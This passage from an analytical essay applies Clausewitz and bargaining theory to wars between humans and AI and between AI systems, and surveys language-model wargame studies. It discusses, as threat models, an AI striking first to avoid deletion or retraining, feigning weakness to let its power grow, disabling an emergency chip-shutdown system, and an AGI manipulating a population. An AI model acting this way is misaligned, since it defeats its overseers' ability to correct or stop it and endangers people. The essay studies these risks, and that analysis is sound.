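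For the governments, war now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole first pot today. In the second round, the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it will leave them at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28, and the governments attack.

Both sides would do better than war if the governments kept 0.8 of each pot. The governments would have 1.6, which is more than war offers them, and the AI would have 0.4 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from a war now. But the governments could not trust the AI to accept 0.2 in the second round, when it could get 0.72 by fighting. The AI might sincerely want to make the promise today, but the governments know what its interests will be later. This is a commitment problem, and better information would not solve it.

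Whether bargaining can prevent war depends heavily on the size of the shift. If the governments' later chance of winning fell only to 0.3, the AI could just avoid war by giving up the entire first pot. Goldstein also cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents can usually bargain their way through gradual shifts, which makes sudden ones the most dangerous.

Goldstein expects AI to become much more powerful, and to do so suddenly. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities abruptly, and they may increasingly help to improve their successors. The evidence for abrupt gains is open to dispute, because Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of them came from how researchers scored the tests. The predictable gains are in how accurately models predict text, which is very different from the ability to win battles.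 The most worrying possibility is an AI that speeds up AI research, because its power could grow both quickly and by a large amount.

Goldstein's historical examples include Sparta's fear of Athens, which Thucydides blamed for the Peloponnesian War, and Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was a single raid rather than a war. Governments might respond to an AI that is gaining power by destroying one data centre or stopping one training run, and the AI might or might not retaliate.

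Sometimes the deal itself would shift the balance of power. Control of the Golan Heights affected the balance between Israel and its neighbours, because whoever held the high ground would be stronger in the next war. Similarly, governments that agreed never to switch the AI off, as it demands in case 3, would give up their main means of punishing it for breaking the agreement. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in any deal that allowed an AI to improve itself, since even limited improvement would make it somewhat more powerful.

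The argument implies that people should attack while AI is still weak, but it treats humanity as a single player who would collect the whole 1.44. In practice, the company that owns a powerful system earns money from it, and a government that stops its own AI may fall behind others that don't. Each might prefer to let the system grow even if humanity as a whole would do better to stop it. The AI would also have reason to wait, because its power relative to humanity would be growing, and it would gain by seeming weaker and more obliging than it was. A government might then not discover the shift in power until after it had happened.

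### Why a limited war might become total

Goldstein's third cause affects how far a war would escalate more than whether it would start. Each side in a total war tries to incapacitate the other completely, while in a limited war each may only be trying to improve its position for a later settlement. He gives the following payoffs.

| | AI wages total war | AI limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans wage total war** | 0.1 each | Humans 0.3, AI 0 |
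| **Humans limit the war** | Humans 0, AI 0.3 | 0.4 each |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but a side that shows restraint alone gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the AI will show restraint, restraint is worth 0.4*q* to the humans, while total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2*q*. Restraint is therefore better for the humans only if the AI is more than 50% likely to show it too, and the AI faces the same calculation about the humans.

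Clausewitz thought that modest purposes help to keep wars limited. In this game, two sides with modest purposes may still fight a total war because they mistrust each other, even when both prefer a limited one.

According to Schelling, whom Goldstein follows here, people solve such problems with focal points, which are options so conspicuous that each side expects the other to choose them. For example, people who are promised a prize if they all write down the same positive number without conferring tend to choose 1. Warring sides have used rivers, coastlines and the difference between nuclear and other weapons as limits. Schelling added that a limit works better if each side can answer a violation in kind, as when a country that bombs its enemy's cities can expect its own to be bombed.

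An AI may have no cities, civilians or farmland to lose, and biological weapons would not affect it. Its data centres may be in human cities, so people could not bomb them without killing their own civilians. Goldstein concludes that humans and AI would struggle to find limits that protected both sides, and that their war might escalate towards total war even if neither side wanted it to.

This seems too pessimistic about what can serve as a limit. The two sides need a line they both recognise and something each would lose by crossing it, but they need not lose the same kind of thing. In case 3, the governments could spare certain data centres as long as the AI spared the power supply to hospitals. The AI would also know from human writing which lines people think important, and it could propose one, unlike players who write down numbers in silence. Goldstein argues more convincingly that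 the two sides would have no record of past restraint on which to base the necessary 50% confidence. His conclusion also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from waging total war against a restrained enemy were above 0.4, each side would want to do so whatever it expected the other to do, and a focal point would not help.

### Goldstein's remedies

Each cause of war suggests a different remedy. To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. To prevent large shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI can improve and restrict its use in developing better AI. In the two-round example, a limit that kept the governments' later chance at 0.3 or above would make peace possible. But such limits constrain only those who comply, and developers and governments have as much reason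 to evade them as the AI does.

To supply focal points, he suggests making AI more like us. Designers could separate civilian systems from military ones, or give AI systems physical bodies. Governments could set aside a territory such as Antarctica for an AI state, so that a war might centre on its borders. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish "price lists" of retaliation. Such a list might match each human city with a computing cluster that the AI would lose if it attacked the city. This would deter the AI only if the AI could not easily move its work elsewhere.

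Two of Goldstein's suggestions are hard to combine. He wants AI systems to reason as humans do, so that both sides will estimate the odds alike. He also suggests building AI systems that think very differently from one another, so that they would struggle to act together against people. But systems that all reason like humans can hardly think very differently from one another.

Goldstein's political proposals rest on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. He would therefore either make AI systems citizens of existing democracies or help found a democratic AI state. Researchers disagree about why democracies keep the peace with each other. If the reason is that voters dislike suffering the losses of war, it might not apply to AI voters who could restore themselves from a backup. AI voters who could copy themselves could also multiply their votes.

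### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

Goldstein has developed trade further than any other remedy. Peter Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. The law already extends these rights beyond humans to corporations.

Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it at will, and has strong reason to do so if the AI's goals turn out to be wrong. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, in which "attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently.

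| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other does not. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is harsher than Goldstein's bargaining model because neither side can make a promise the other could rely on.

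Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a legal right not to be switched off raises the AI's payoff for obedience to 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500 for exploiting it. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting. But the example works only because the prize for a one-sided attack is large, at 5,000. The AI must get more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they would rather leave the AI alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If the prize were 3,999, no right of this kind could keep the peace. Humans also give something up every day that they respect the right, so an AI would have grounds to expect them to abolish it.

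A treaty in which both sides promised never to attack would fail because, if one side broke it and won, the loser would have no court left in which to sue.

Courts can enforce small agreements, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes, and then make more bargains of this kind. In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by a successful attack.

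The calculation assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that without this assumption, trade would generally just need more exchanges. With their numbers, this is true only if the parties discount very little from one exchange to the next. If each exchange is worth a fraction *r* of the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *r*), which is more than 5,000 only if *r* is above 0.9994. Below that, trade never catches up with conquest. If the exchanges happen daily, the parties can discount the future by about 20% a year, which is not very demanding. If they happen once a year, the parties can discount it by only about 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts and say that their exact numbers do not matter, but the result depends on how large and frequent the gains from trade are compared with the prize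 for winning a war.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade does not remove the danger of mistrust either. A side that expects an attack should still attack first. If lasting trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should choose trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will not attack. At 6,000 the required confidence falls to 50%, and at 14,000 to 10%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AI systems the rights early, before they are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a declaration.

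They cite some evidence that commerce reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were important trading partners. All these examples also concern people, and an AI might do without us more easily than people can do without each other.

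### Whether trade would last

Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that an AI that could do every job better than people might still have a use for them. They describe a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She is quicker at it than an accountant, but she does better to pay one $300 because her half-hour is worth $500. An AI whose computing time was very valuable might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason.

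The lawyer hires the accountant because she lacks time. An AI can copy itself, so its limits are more likely to be chips or electricity. If it is short of chips, people are useful to it because they do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein admit that it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would find new sources of energy first.

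Comparative advantage also implies only that an AI could gain more by hiring people than by ignoring them. The AI might gain still more by seizing their land and power stations, depending on how many resources it would use up or lose in the war.

Another objection is that an AI with rights could grow rich and spend the money on chips, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI dangerous enough for rights to matter would attack without them, so at worst rights would delay the war. They would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without supervision or to invest in weapons, and require them to disclose what they used their computing power for. A fine cannot deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, but an AI with property and contracts would have something to lose by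 disobeying. They would refuse AI systems any right to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying.

Delay can do harm, though, if power is shifting. In Goldstein's own account, humans are most tempted to fight early because they expect their chances to get worse. Rights that postponed a war until humans' chance of winning had fallen from 90% to 10% would make things much worse. Whether rights help then depends on the duties, and Goldstein thinks a term like a ban on self-improvement is the kind humans and AI would find hardest to agree on. The claim that war is coming anyway also depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right model. Salib and Goldstein chose it partly because it is the hardest case to solve, and they mention other models in which two sides that trust each other can keep the peace without new rights.

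Governments could also make war worse for the AI instead of making peace better. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off-switch need not be perfectly reliable to deter an attack. They also suggest an emergency system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI seized power. The loss of chips would hurt the AI far more than it hurt people. In the bargaining model, this raises *d*, which widens the range of possible deals. But an AI that knew about the system would have a strong reason to disable it first.

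### What the weaker side can expect

A deal that both sides prefer to war may be terrible for the weaker side. Suppose that the AI would win with probability 0.99 and that the war would destroy only 1% of the pot. The AI then expects 0.9801 of the pot from fighting, and the humans expect 0.0099. Every deal that both prefer to war would leave humanity with between about 1% and 2% of the pot. If the pot were the world's land, people would have to live on less than 2% of it, although they now use roughly a third of it for farming alone.

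Even this settlement would be fragile. When war destroys so little, a disagreement of just over one percentage point about the odds is enough to prevent a deal. If the humans thought the AI had a 97% chance of winning and the AI thought it had a 99% chance, the humans would concede at most 0.9703 and the AI would demand at least 0.9801.

The bargaining model therefore offers limited reassurance, even though war harms both sides. People do well out of the bargain if they have a fair chance of winning or could inflict heavy losses on the AI even in defeat. If they can do neither, peace depends on the AI, which gains almost nothing from it.

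### How much of Clausewitz remains

In Goldstein's model, as in Clausewitz's theory, war is a means to an end. Each side compares what it expects to gain by fighting with what it could get from a settlement, and stops fighting when the settlement looks better. This matches Clausewitz's account of surrender, and both accounts apply to an AI whether or not it is conscious.

The bargaining model of war starts from the idea that governments could compare their strengths and settle without fighting, which Clausewitz called "algebraic action" and dismissed as a fallacy. Fearon asks why governments don't do this. He answers that they may disagree about their relative strength or distrust each other's promises, whereas Clausewitz thought that such a comparison left out passion.

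We can put passion back into the model as a value that people place on punishing the AI. In the original example, each side has an even chance of winning and expects 0.4 from war. If people hate the AI so much that punishing it is worth a further 0.25 to them, they will demand at least 0.65, but the AI will concede at most 0.6. Anger on one side is then enough to cause a war, even if both sides agree about the odds and could trust each other completely. Goldstein briefly mentions, as additional causes, fears like those that precede ethnic violence and leaders who might blame AI for unemployment and start a war as a diversion. These may be as likely to start a war as the causes he analyses.

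He deliberately leaves out community, setting aside the rivalries within each side because nobody can forecast them. This simplifies the model, but somebody has to accept a deal and make others keep to it. An AI company might agree to terms that its government rejected, and one government might make a separate peace. The model also omits friction. It includes luck through *p*, as in a lottery, but Clausewitz's friction is broader, covering the countless small difficulties that make war in practice differ from war on paper. Misread orders and broken machines can leave both sides fighting a far more destructive war than either *p* or *d* would have suggested beforehand.

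The lottery is also an odd picture of war because nobody can stop it halfway. In *Bargaining and War*, Wagner (2000) objected to theories that treat war as the result of a single choice made before it starts. He observed that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop, not because they can no longer fight. War must therefore be part of the bargaining, and a theory has to explain why states fight before they agree. Goldstein cites Wagner on the difference between limited and total war, but still treats war as an alternative to a deal in his main calculations.

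Wagner's view is closer to Clausewitz's claim that political dealings continue during a war, and it fits case 3 better. The AI disables one power grid after another and waits for governments to respond, so each attack is also a move in a negotiation. Fighting can bring the two sides' estimates closer together. In the earlier example, the AI put its chance of winning at 0.7 and the governments put it at 0.4. If a few failed attacks lowered the AI's estimate to 0.6, it would demand only 0.48, and the governments, who would concede 0.52, could make peace. But fighting would not make the AI's promises more reliable. If governments feared what the AI would become, they would have a reason to keep fighting until they had destroyed enough of its computers to stop it from growing, even after both sides agreed about who was winning.

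## War between AI systems

When humans fight an AI, people can decide that the war is no longer worth fighting. In case 2 the people who could make that decision are gone, and in case 4 the belligerents were never human.

### Orders that outlive a government

Suppose case 2 began as a war over a strait. The western state ordered its network to sink every eastern ship that entered, hoping a blockade would make the eastern state give up its claim to some islands. The eastern state ordered its own network to keep the strait open. Both governments then collapsed, but automated factories kept supplying drones, and a month later the fighting looked the same as before.

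Purposes often outlive the people who set them. A foundation may spend a dead founder's money for centuries, but living trustees decide what the founder would have wanted, and a court can change the terms if they become pointless. The networks have no trustees, so it matters how much of the purpose the governments passed on to them.

If the western government instructed its network only to keep eastern ships out, it gave the network a military aim without the political purpose. Clausewitz writes in Book I, Chapter 2 that once a war takes more effort than its purpose is worth, the belligerent must give up the purpose and make peace. The network cannot make that comparison, because its instructions don't mention the islands or their value. It will use everything it has to maintain the blockade, even if nobody wants to use the strait any more. If engineers had included the islands and how much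 to risk for them in its instructions, the network could detect that nobody in the east still claimed them and end the blockade.

Some soldiers have also fought on after their side lost. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda held out on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, more than 28 years after Japan surrendered. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as enemy tricks, and gave up only when his former commander came and relieved him of his duties. A network built to resist deception would probably reject news of peace in the same way. Unlike Onoda, however, the networks could fight on even with accurate information, and they have no commander who can relieve them.

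The crew of the *Shenandoah*, a Confederate warship, are a closer comparison because their government had ceased to exist. They were still burning American whaling ships in the Bering Sea in June 1865, more than two months after General Lee's surrender. In August the captain, James Waddell, learned from a British ship that the Confederacy had fallen, so he disarmed his ship and sailed to Liverpool. No government was left to order him to stop, but he knew that he had been fighting for a state and that without one he might hang as a pirate. A network programmed only with a military aim cannot infer from the fall of its government that it should stop. Its strikes after that point no longer serve anyone's will, so they are closer to remnants of the war than a continuation of it.

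Governments sometimes want their orders to outlive them. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Retaliation could hardly gain Britain anything by then. An order to retaliate is useful only before an attack, when it may deter an enemy who expects it. Case 2 could therefore result from a sensible policy of deterrence that failed. A government could avoid this by giving its machines orders that lapse unless someone renews them, but then an enemy could disable the whole network by killing the leaders or jamming their messages.

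### Wars for machine motives

Compagnoni approaches conflicts like case 4 through artificial life research on how machines could organise societies with rules for trading and fighting. He suggests that if AGIs developed norms and a shared understanding of the world, they might wage "AGI social wars" for social motives of their own. He thinks we would probably need a new word for such interactions.

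He gives no example of such a motive, but a disputed inheritance could be one. Suppose an AI system shuts down and leaves two edited copies, each of which claims the original's machines and contracts. Other systems take sides because their own claims depend on the same rules of inheritance. People have fought many wars of succession for similar reasons.

Compagnoni thinks war requires a shared understanding of reality. By his analysis, a fight between these two groups would look more like war than a fight between AGIs and people, because groups that accepted the same norms would have that shared understanding.

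We would need a new concept for these conflicts if what we know about war would mislead us about them. An unfamiliar motive is not enough, since Clausewitz thought that every age had its own kind of war but still used one word for what the Tartars and the eighteenth-century kings did. Zweibelson imagines a war between AGIs that humans could not perceive, but even that might be quite ordinary for the belligerents. A better reason for a new concept would be that the conflicts ended in a new way. The two copies might merge into one system that gave weight to both their goals, whereas rival human heirs could at most arrange a marriage. If AI conflicts usually ended in mergers, ideas such as surrender and annexation would describe them poorly. The fighting beforehand could still be war in Clausewitz's sense, so case 4 seems to fit the existing concept, though the belligerents would be new and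 the kinds of peace might be too.

### War by algebra

Clausewitz thought that passion prevented governments from settling a war by comparing their strengths. Compagnoni calls such a settlement "war by algebra" and suggests that AGIs might achieve it. One rational machine would not be enough, he says, because its human commander might overrule it out of passion, or a human enemy might fight on against the odds and force it to use violence. But two purely rational AGIs might calculate the likely result of a battle and then destroy their own forces to match it, which Compagnoni calls "self-violence".

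A rule that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War shows how AI systems might calculate the result of a battle without fighting it. If every unit can fire at every enemy unit and all are equally effective, the number of survivors on the winning side is the square root of the difference between the squares of the two sides' starting numbers. A system with 100 drones would wipe out an enemy's 60 and have √(10,000 − 3,600) = 80 left. If both systems trusted the rule, they could reach the same result without a battle by scrapping 20 drones on the larger side and all 60 on the smaller.

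Neither system has an obvious reason to scrap its drones. If the weaker system gave up the disputed computing capacity, both could keep them. Scrapping its drones might prove that the weaker system would not resume the fight later, but it would also leave that system defenceless against the next demand. The stronger system has even less reason to destroy 20 of its own. The weaker system needs a promise it can rely on, and the calculation doesn't provide one.

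Compagnoni also doubts that the calculation could ever be exact. He compares an ever more intelligent machine to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of everything in the universe and computes the future from it. Such a being would face almost no friction, but he argues that perfect knowledge is impossible because the world is nonlinear, so small causes can have disproportionate effects, and because no representation of events matches them completely. Better measurement may help little. If the error in a forecast doubles every hour, measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately delays the same error by only about ten hours.

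Despite this, Compagnoni concludes that an AGI would suffer no friction compared with humans. This seems too strong, at least for a war between AGIs, because machines would bring new kinds of friction, as Hoffman expected. For example, if thousands of drones run the same software, one fault can stop them all at once. The enemy would also try to be unpredictable, and a system that expects its opponent to guess its route can pick one with a random number generator. The opponent cannot predict that choice, however intelligent it is. Machines might therefore add chance to war deliberately, while Clausewitz thought of it mainly as something commanders had to cope with.

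### Why calculating machines might still fight

Even without passion, two AI systems could fail to reach a deal for the reasons in the bargaining model. Each might know something about its own strength that the other doesn't. In case 4, a system's best weapon may be a flaw it has found in its rival's software, and it cannot prove that it knows of the flaw without letting the rival repair it. Its word alone proves nothing, because a system that had found no flaw could make the same claim. The two could ask a neutral program to inspect them both and report only each side's odds of winning, but each would have to trust the program and believe that the other had hidden nothing from the program.

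Shifting power could also be more dangerous between machines than between states. If one system is about to finish a much better version of itself, its rival may prefer to attack before the upgrade is complete. The improving system could remove this reason for war if it could bind itself not to use its new strength. Governments struggle to make such promises believable, but AI systems might have better ways to do so.

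In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni examines what such commitments would do. He imagines two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who dispute a resource. Before they bargain, each must choose a procedure, which he calls a program, for deciding what to demand and what to do if the demands conflict.

An agent can choose its program gradually. At any moment it can commit to a constraint, such as never accepting less than half, and try to show the other agent that it has done so, perhaps after a delay. It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments. It can also wait and use the time to think or to develop better ways of committing.

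A program can take the other agent's program into account. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. The bargaining phase begins at time *T*, when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. The agents then tell each other their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If the demands are incompatible, such as when Alice insists on 50% and Bob on 70%, each does what it said it would, which may be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

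Human leaders can also commit themselves, for example by staking their reputations on a public promise. But nobody can inspect a leader's brain to check that he means it, and he cannot rewrite what he wants. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs might make their commitments verifiable with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. An AI might hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. It might also use further training to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats, so that an enemy who carried out a threat would damage something the AI did not originally care about.

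Commitments of this kind might prevent a war over shifting power, but they could also cause one. Suppose again that two systems have an even chance of winning and that war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each then expects 0.4 of the pot from fighting. If neither commits, they split the pot equally. But either could lock in a demand for 0.55, and the other would accept the remaining 0.45 rather than fight. If both locked in that demand, the two demands would exceed the pot and the systems would fight.

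| | Bob locks in 0.55 | Bob stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice locks in 0.55** | War: 0.4 each | Alice 0.55, Bob 0.45 |
| **Alice stays flexible** | Alice 0.45, Bob 0.55 | 0.5 each |

If *q* is the chance that Bob locks in his demand, locking in is worth 0.55 − 0.15*q* to Alice, and staying flexible is worth 0.5 − 0.05*q*, so locking in is better for her whenever *q* is below 50%. If each locks in half the time without knowing what the other has done, they will fight in a quarter of cases, even though both know the odds exactly and neither breaks a promise. The danger comes from the delay, since an agent that could see the other's commitment before choosing would settle for 0.45. Alice could close her channel to show Bob that committing early won't influence her, but DiGiovanni notes that Bob might do the same.

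DiGiovanni leaves out private information and unreliable promises, which makes the effect of commitments alone easier to see. He doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its strategy alone. His model describes how two AIs could end up at war but not how likely that is. Clausewitz refused to compare war to a mine, but a war between two systems that had locked in their demands would be quite like one, unless their programs allowed them to renegotiate.

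Some commitments could make incompatible demands less harmful. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. A related paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), analyses players who commit in advance to act in a real game according to the outcome of a "token game". For example, two AI systems with incompatible demands could simulate their war, a form of Clausewitz's "war by algebra", and give the whole pot to the winner. Each would then expect 0.5 instead of 0.4, because the simulated war would destroy nothing. The arrangement would still fail if the loser could break its commitment, and DiGiovanni warns that AIs might already have locked in commitments that rule it out.

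### Language models as rival states

Experiments in which language models play the leaders of rival states provide some evidence about how AI systems behave in a conflict. In an early experiment, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight simulated nations in that experiment responded to one another over 14 days, choosing from 27 options that ranged from negotiating to starting a war.

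Payne's simulated nuclear crises lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The models picked from a ladder of 30 options running from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

Communication did little to prevent escalation. The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time on average, but only half the time for Gemini 3 Flash. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated in only 25% of cases. Pairing a model with a copy of itself did not reliably prevent escalation either. A game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while a game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

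Payne also built friction into the game. Each nuclear move had a 5–15% chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps on the ladder, and only the side that made the move knew that the increase was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation and an accident raised it to all-out nuclear war. Payne takes this as support for Clausewitz's view that friction can push a war beyond anyone's intentions. The game shows that friction can have this effect on machines, but not how much friction they would meet in a real war, because Payne set the accident rate.

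Payne also gave the models their purposes. He made one state the aggressor and the other the defender, and wrote a biography for each leader. One model cited a risk to its "personal legacy", which one leader's profile lists as a primary concern. In the games about rising and declining powers, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, but Payne had told them in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further on a turn usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In response to the charge that Cold War framing primed the models, Payne points out that each model played both states and kept its own style. That shows that the models differ, but all of them were still leading a state in a contest they were meant to win.

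A smaller test suggests that the assigned purpose matters a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own agendas, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This fits Clausewitz's claim that the political purpose governs how hard a belligerent fights. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot rule out another explanation: *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes escalation to training texts full of coercive strategy. League and Dawson's players could also write their own moves, whereas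 Payne's had to choose from a menu.

Other simulations have produced more restraint than Payne's. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and most crises ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used real countries and a much larger sample in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. These figures are not comparable with Payne's 95%, which counts whole games, each giving a model many chances to use a weapon.

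When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. An opponent with a perfect copy of such a model often couldn't predict its next move, which makes what Clausewitz called "war by algebra" harder. The researchers caused part of this variation by shuffling the options and using a setting that makes answers partly random. They also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

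Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may be strategically appropriate because countries' situations differ, but the models may also have been repeating what people write about North Korea. Two AI systems fighting over computing capacity for their own ends would not be advising a country, so a country's reputation would not influence how they fought. They could be either more or less violent than the models in these games.

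## Proposals to replace Clausewitz, and the case for keeping him

People could read every move in those simulated crises, but Zweibelson (2023) argued in *The Singleton Paradox* that humans might be unable to understand, or even notice, a war fought by a far more capable system. Zweibelson, a retired US Army infantry officer who was then directing US Space Command's Strategic Innovation Group, thinks Clausewitz's theory would fail in such a war.

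### The singleton

He starts by observing that human minds produced war and every theory of it. An AI might develop ideas about war that people could not reach, because those ideas require more intelligence than people have or a nonhuman way of thinking.

The AI Zweibelson has in mind is a "singleton", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and control such things as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could also be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that people everywhere followed and enforced, but Zweibelson is mainly concerned with a superintelligent AI that takes over every important decision.

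He imagines that such an AI might end war, either by settling every dispute persuasively or by exterminating humanity. It might keep people in a kind of zoo without their knowing it, as ants in a museum cannot tell that their colony is not in the wild. It might leave governments in charge of weapons that no longer worked or, for its own reasons, let humans go on fighting each other.

A singleton that ended war would not refute Clausewitz, just as eradicating measles would not refute our account of how it spreads. War needs an opponent who resists, and a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, has no rival within reach. Earth's government would not be a singleton if there were even one independent space colony nearby.

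Fighting that continued under a singleton would be harder for Clausewitz's theory to explain. Two human states might each have a purpose but need the singleton's permission to keep fighting. Similarly, American pressure made Britain and France stop at Suez in 1956, but a historian can explain that by also looking at American policy. Under a singleton, people might not know there was another policy to look for.

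### Phantasmal war

In 2023 Zweibelson called all this far off, but in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) he expects AGI within about a decade and thinks 2027 to 2030 may be decisive. He opens with a story in which the United States and China each have an AGI, and American rules forbid any AGI to harm a human. In May 2030 the American system persuades the government to give it control of all national defence. Within twelve hours the Chinese system judges the threat almost certain and attacks. The two systems destroy each other unseen. Nobody can repair the technology that depended on them, so humanity falls back to the seventeenth century, and neither country knows which side won.

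He calls this "phantasmal war", a conflict that extends beyond the physical world or takes a form humans cannot detect. It could also be a war against people. An AGI might flood a society with convincing falsehoods, wreck its markets and paralyse its services until its members no longer knew what was real, while its soldiers stayed in their barracks.

In a second story, China prepares to invade Taiwan, and almost overnight 80% of Taiwanese stop wanting to resist. The only pattern outsiders can find is that the other 20% seem either not to use certain social media or to have little access to computers.

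### Techno-eschatology

Zweibelson proposes a new philosophy of war, "techno-eschatology", to deal with these possibilities. Eschatology is the study of the end of the world. He takes the idea from Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who edited a 1968 edition of *On War*. Rapoport used the phrase "eschatological philosophy of war" for the belief that history is heading for a final battle, after which there will be no more war. Some religions teach this, and so did Marxists who expected a world revolution. In Zweibelson's version, technology leads to the final battle. He suggests that AGI could begin rapidly transforming the world as soon as 2030, and that wars may still occur during this period but never afterwards.

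He accepts that conventional ideas about war may work for the race between countries to build AGI, and that people will cling to them if another country wins it. But he thinks no existing philosophy of war will be relevant once an unconstrained AGI turns against humanity. As a compromise, he would accept some fusion of techno-eschatology with modern military theory.

Zweibelson also makes an exception for Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist who held that war is deception and that the best general wins without a battle. He thinks Sun Tzu's is the only existing school that leaves enough room for phantasmal war. But Sun Tzu was human too, so if his ideas can describe what an AGI does, Clausewitz's theory can't be disqualified just because a human wrote it.

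### From "we could not understand it" to "Clausewitz does not apply"

Zweibelson does not set out his argument in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Human minds made every theory of war.
2. A superintelligent AI could fight in ways that human minds cannot grasp.
3. A theory made by human minds cannot apply to a conflict that they cannot grasp.
4. Therefore Clausewitz's theory cannot apply to such a conflict.

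The argument fails because something can be described accurately even if the people it affects do not understand it. While Stuxnet was damaging Iran's centrifuges, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings. They may have blamed faulty parts, but the cause was sabotage. Zweibelson himself notes that ancient armies believed gods decided their battles. A historian can explain how those armies won or lost without sharing that belief.

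Zweibelson could reply that war is unlike the things physicists describe, because people created it. In *War Becoming Phantasmal* (2024), he holds that war exists only as long as humans collectively maintain the idea of it. He quotes the philosopher John Searle's example of a cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that more people die than at the Battle of Austerlitz. Searle says it would still be a party, not a war, because what people think they are doing helps determine what it is.

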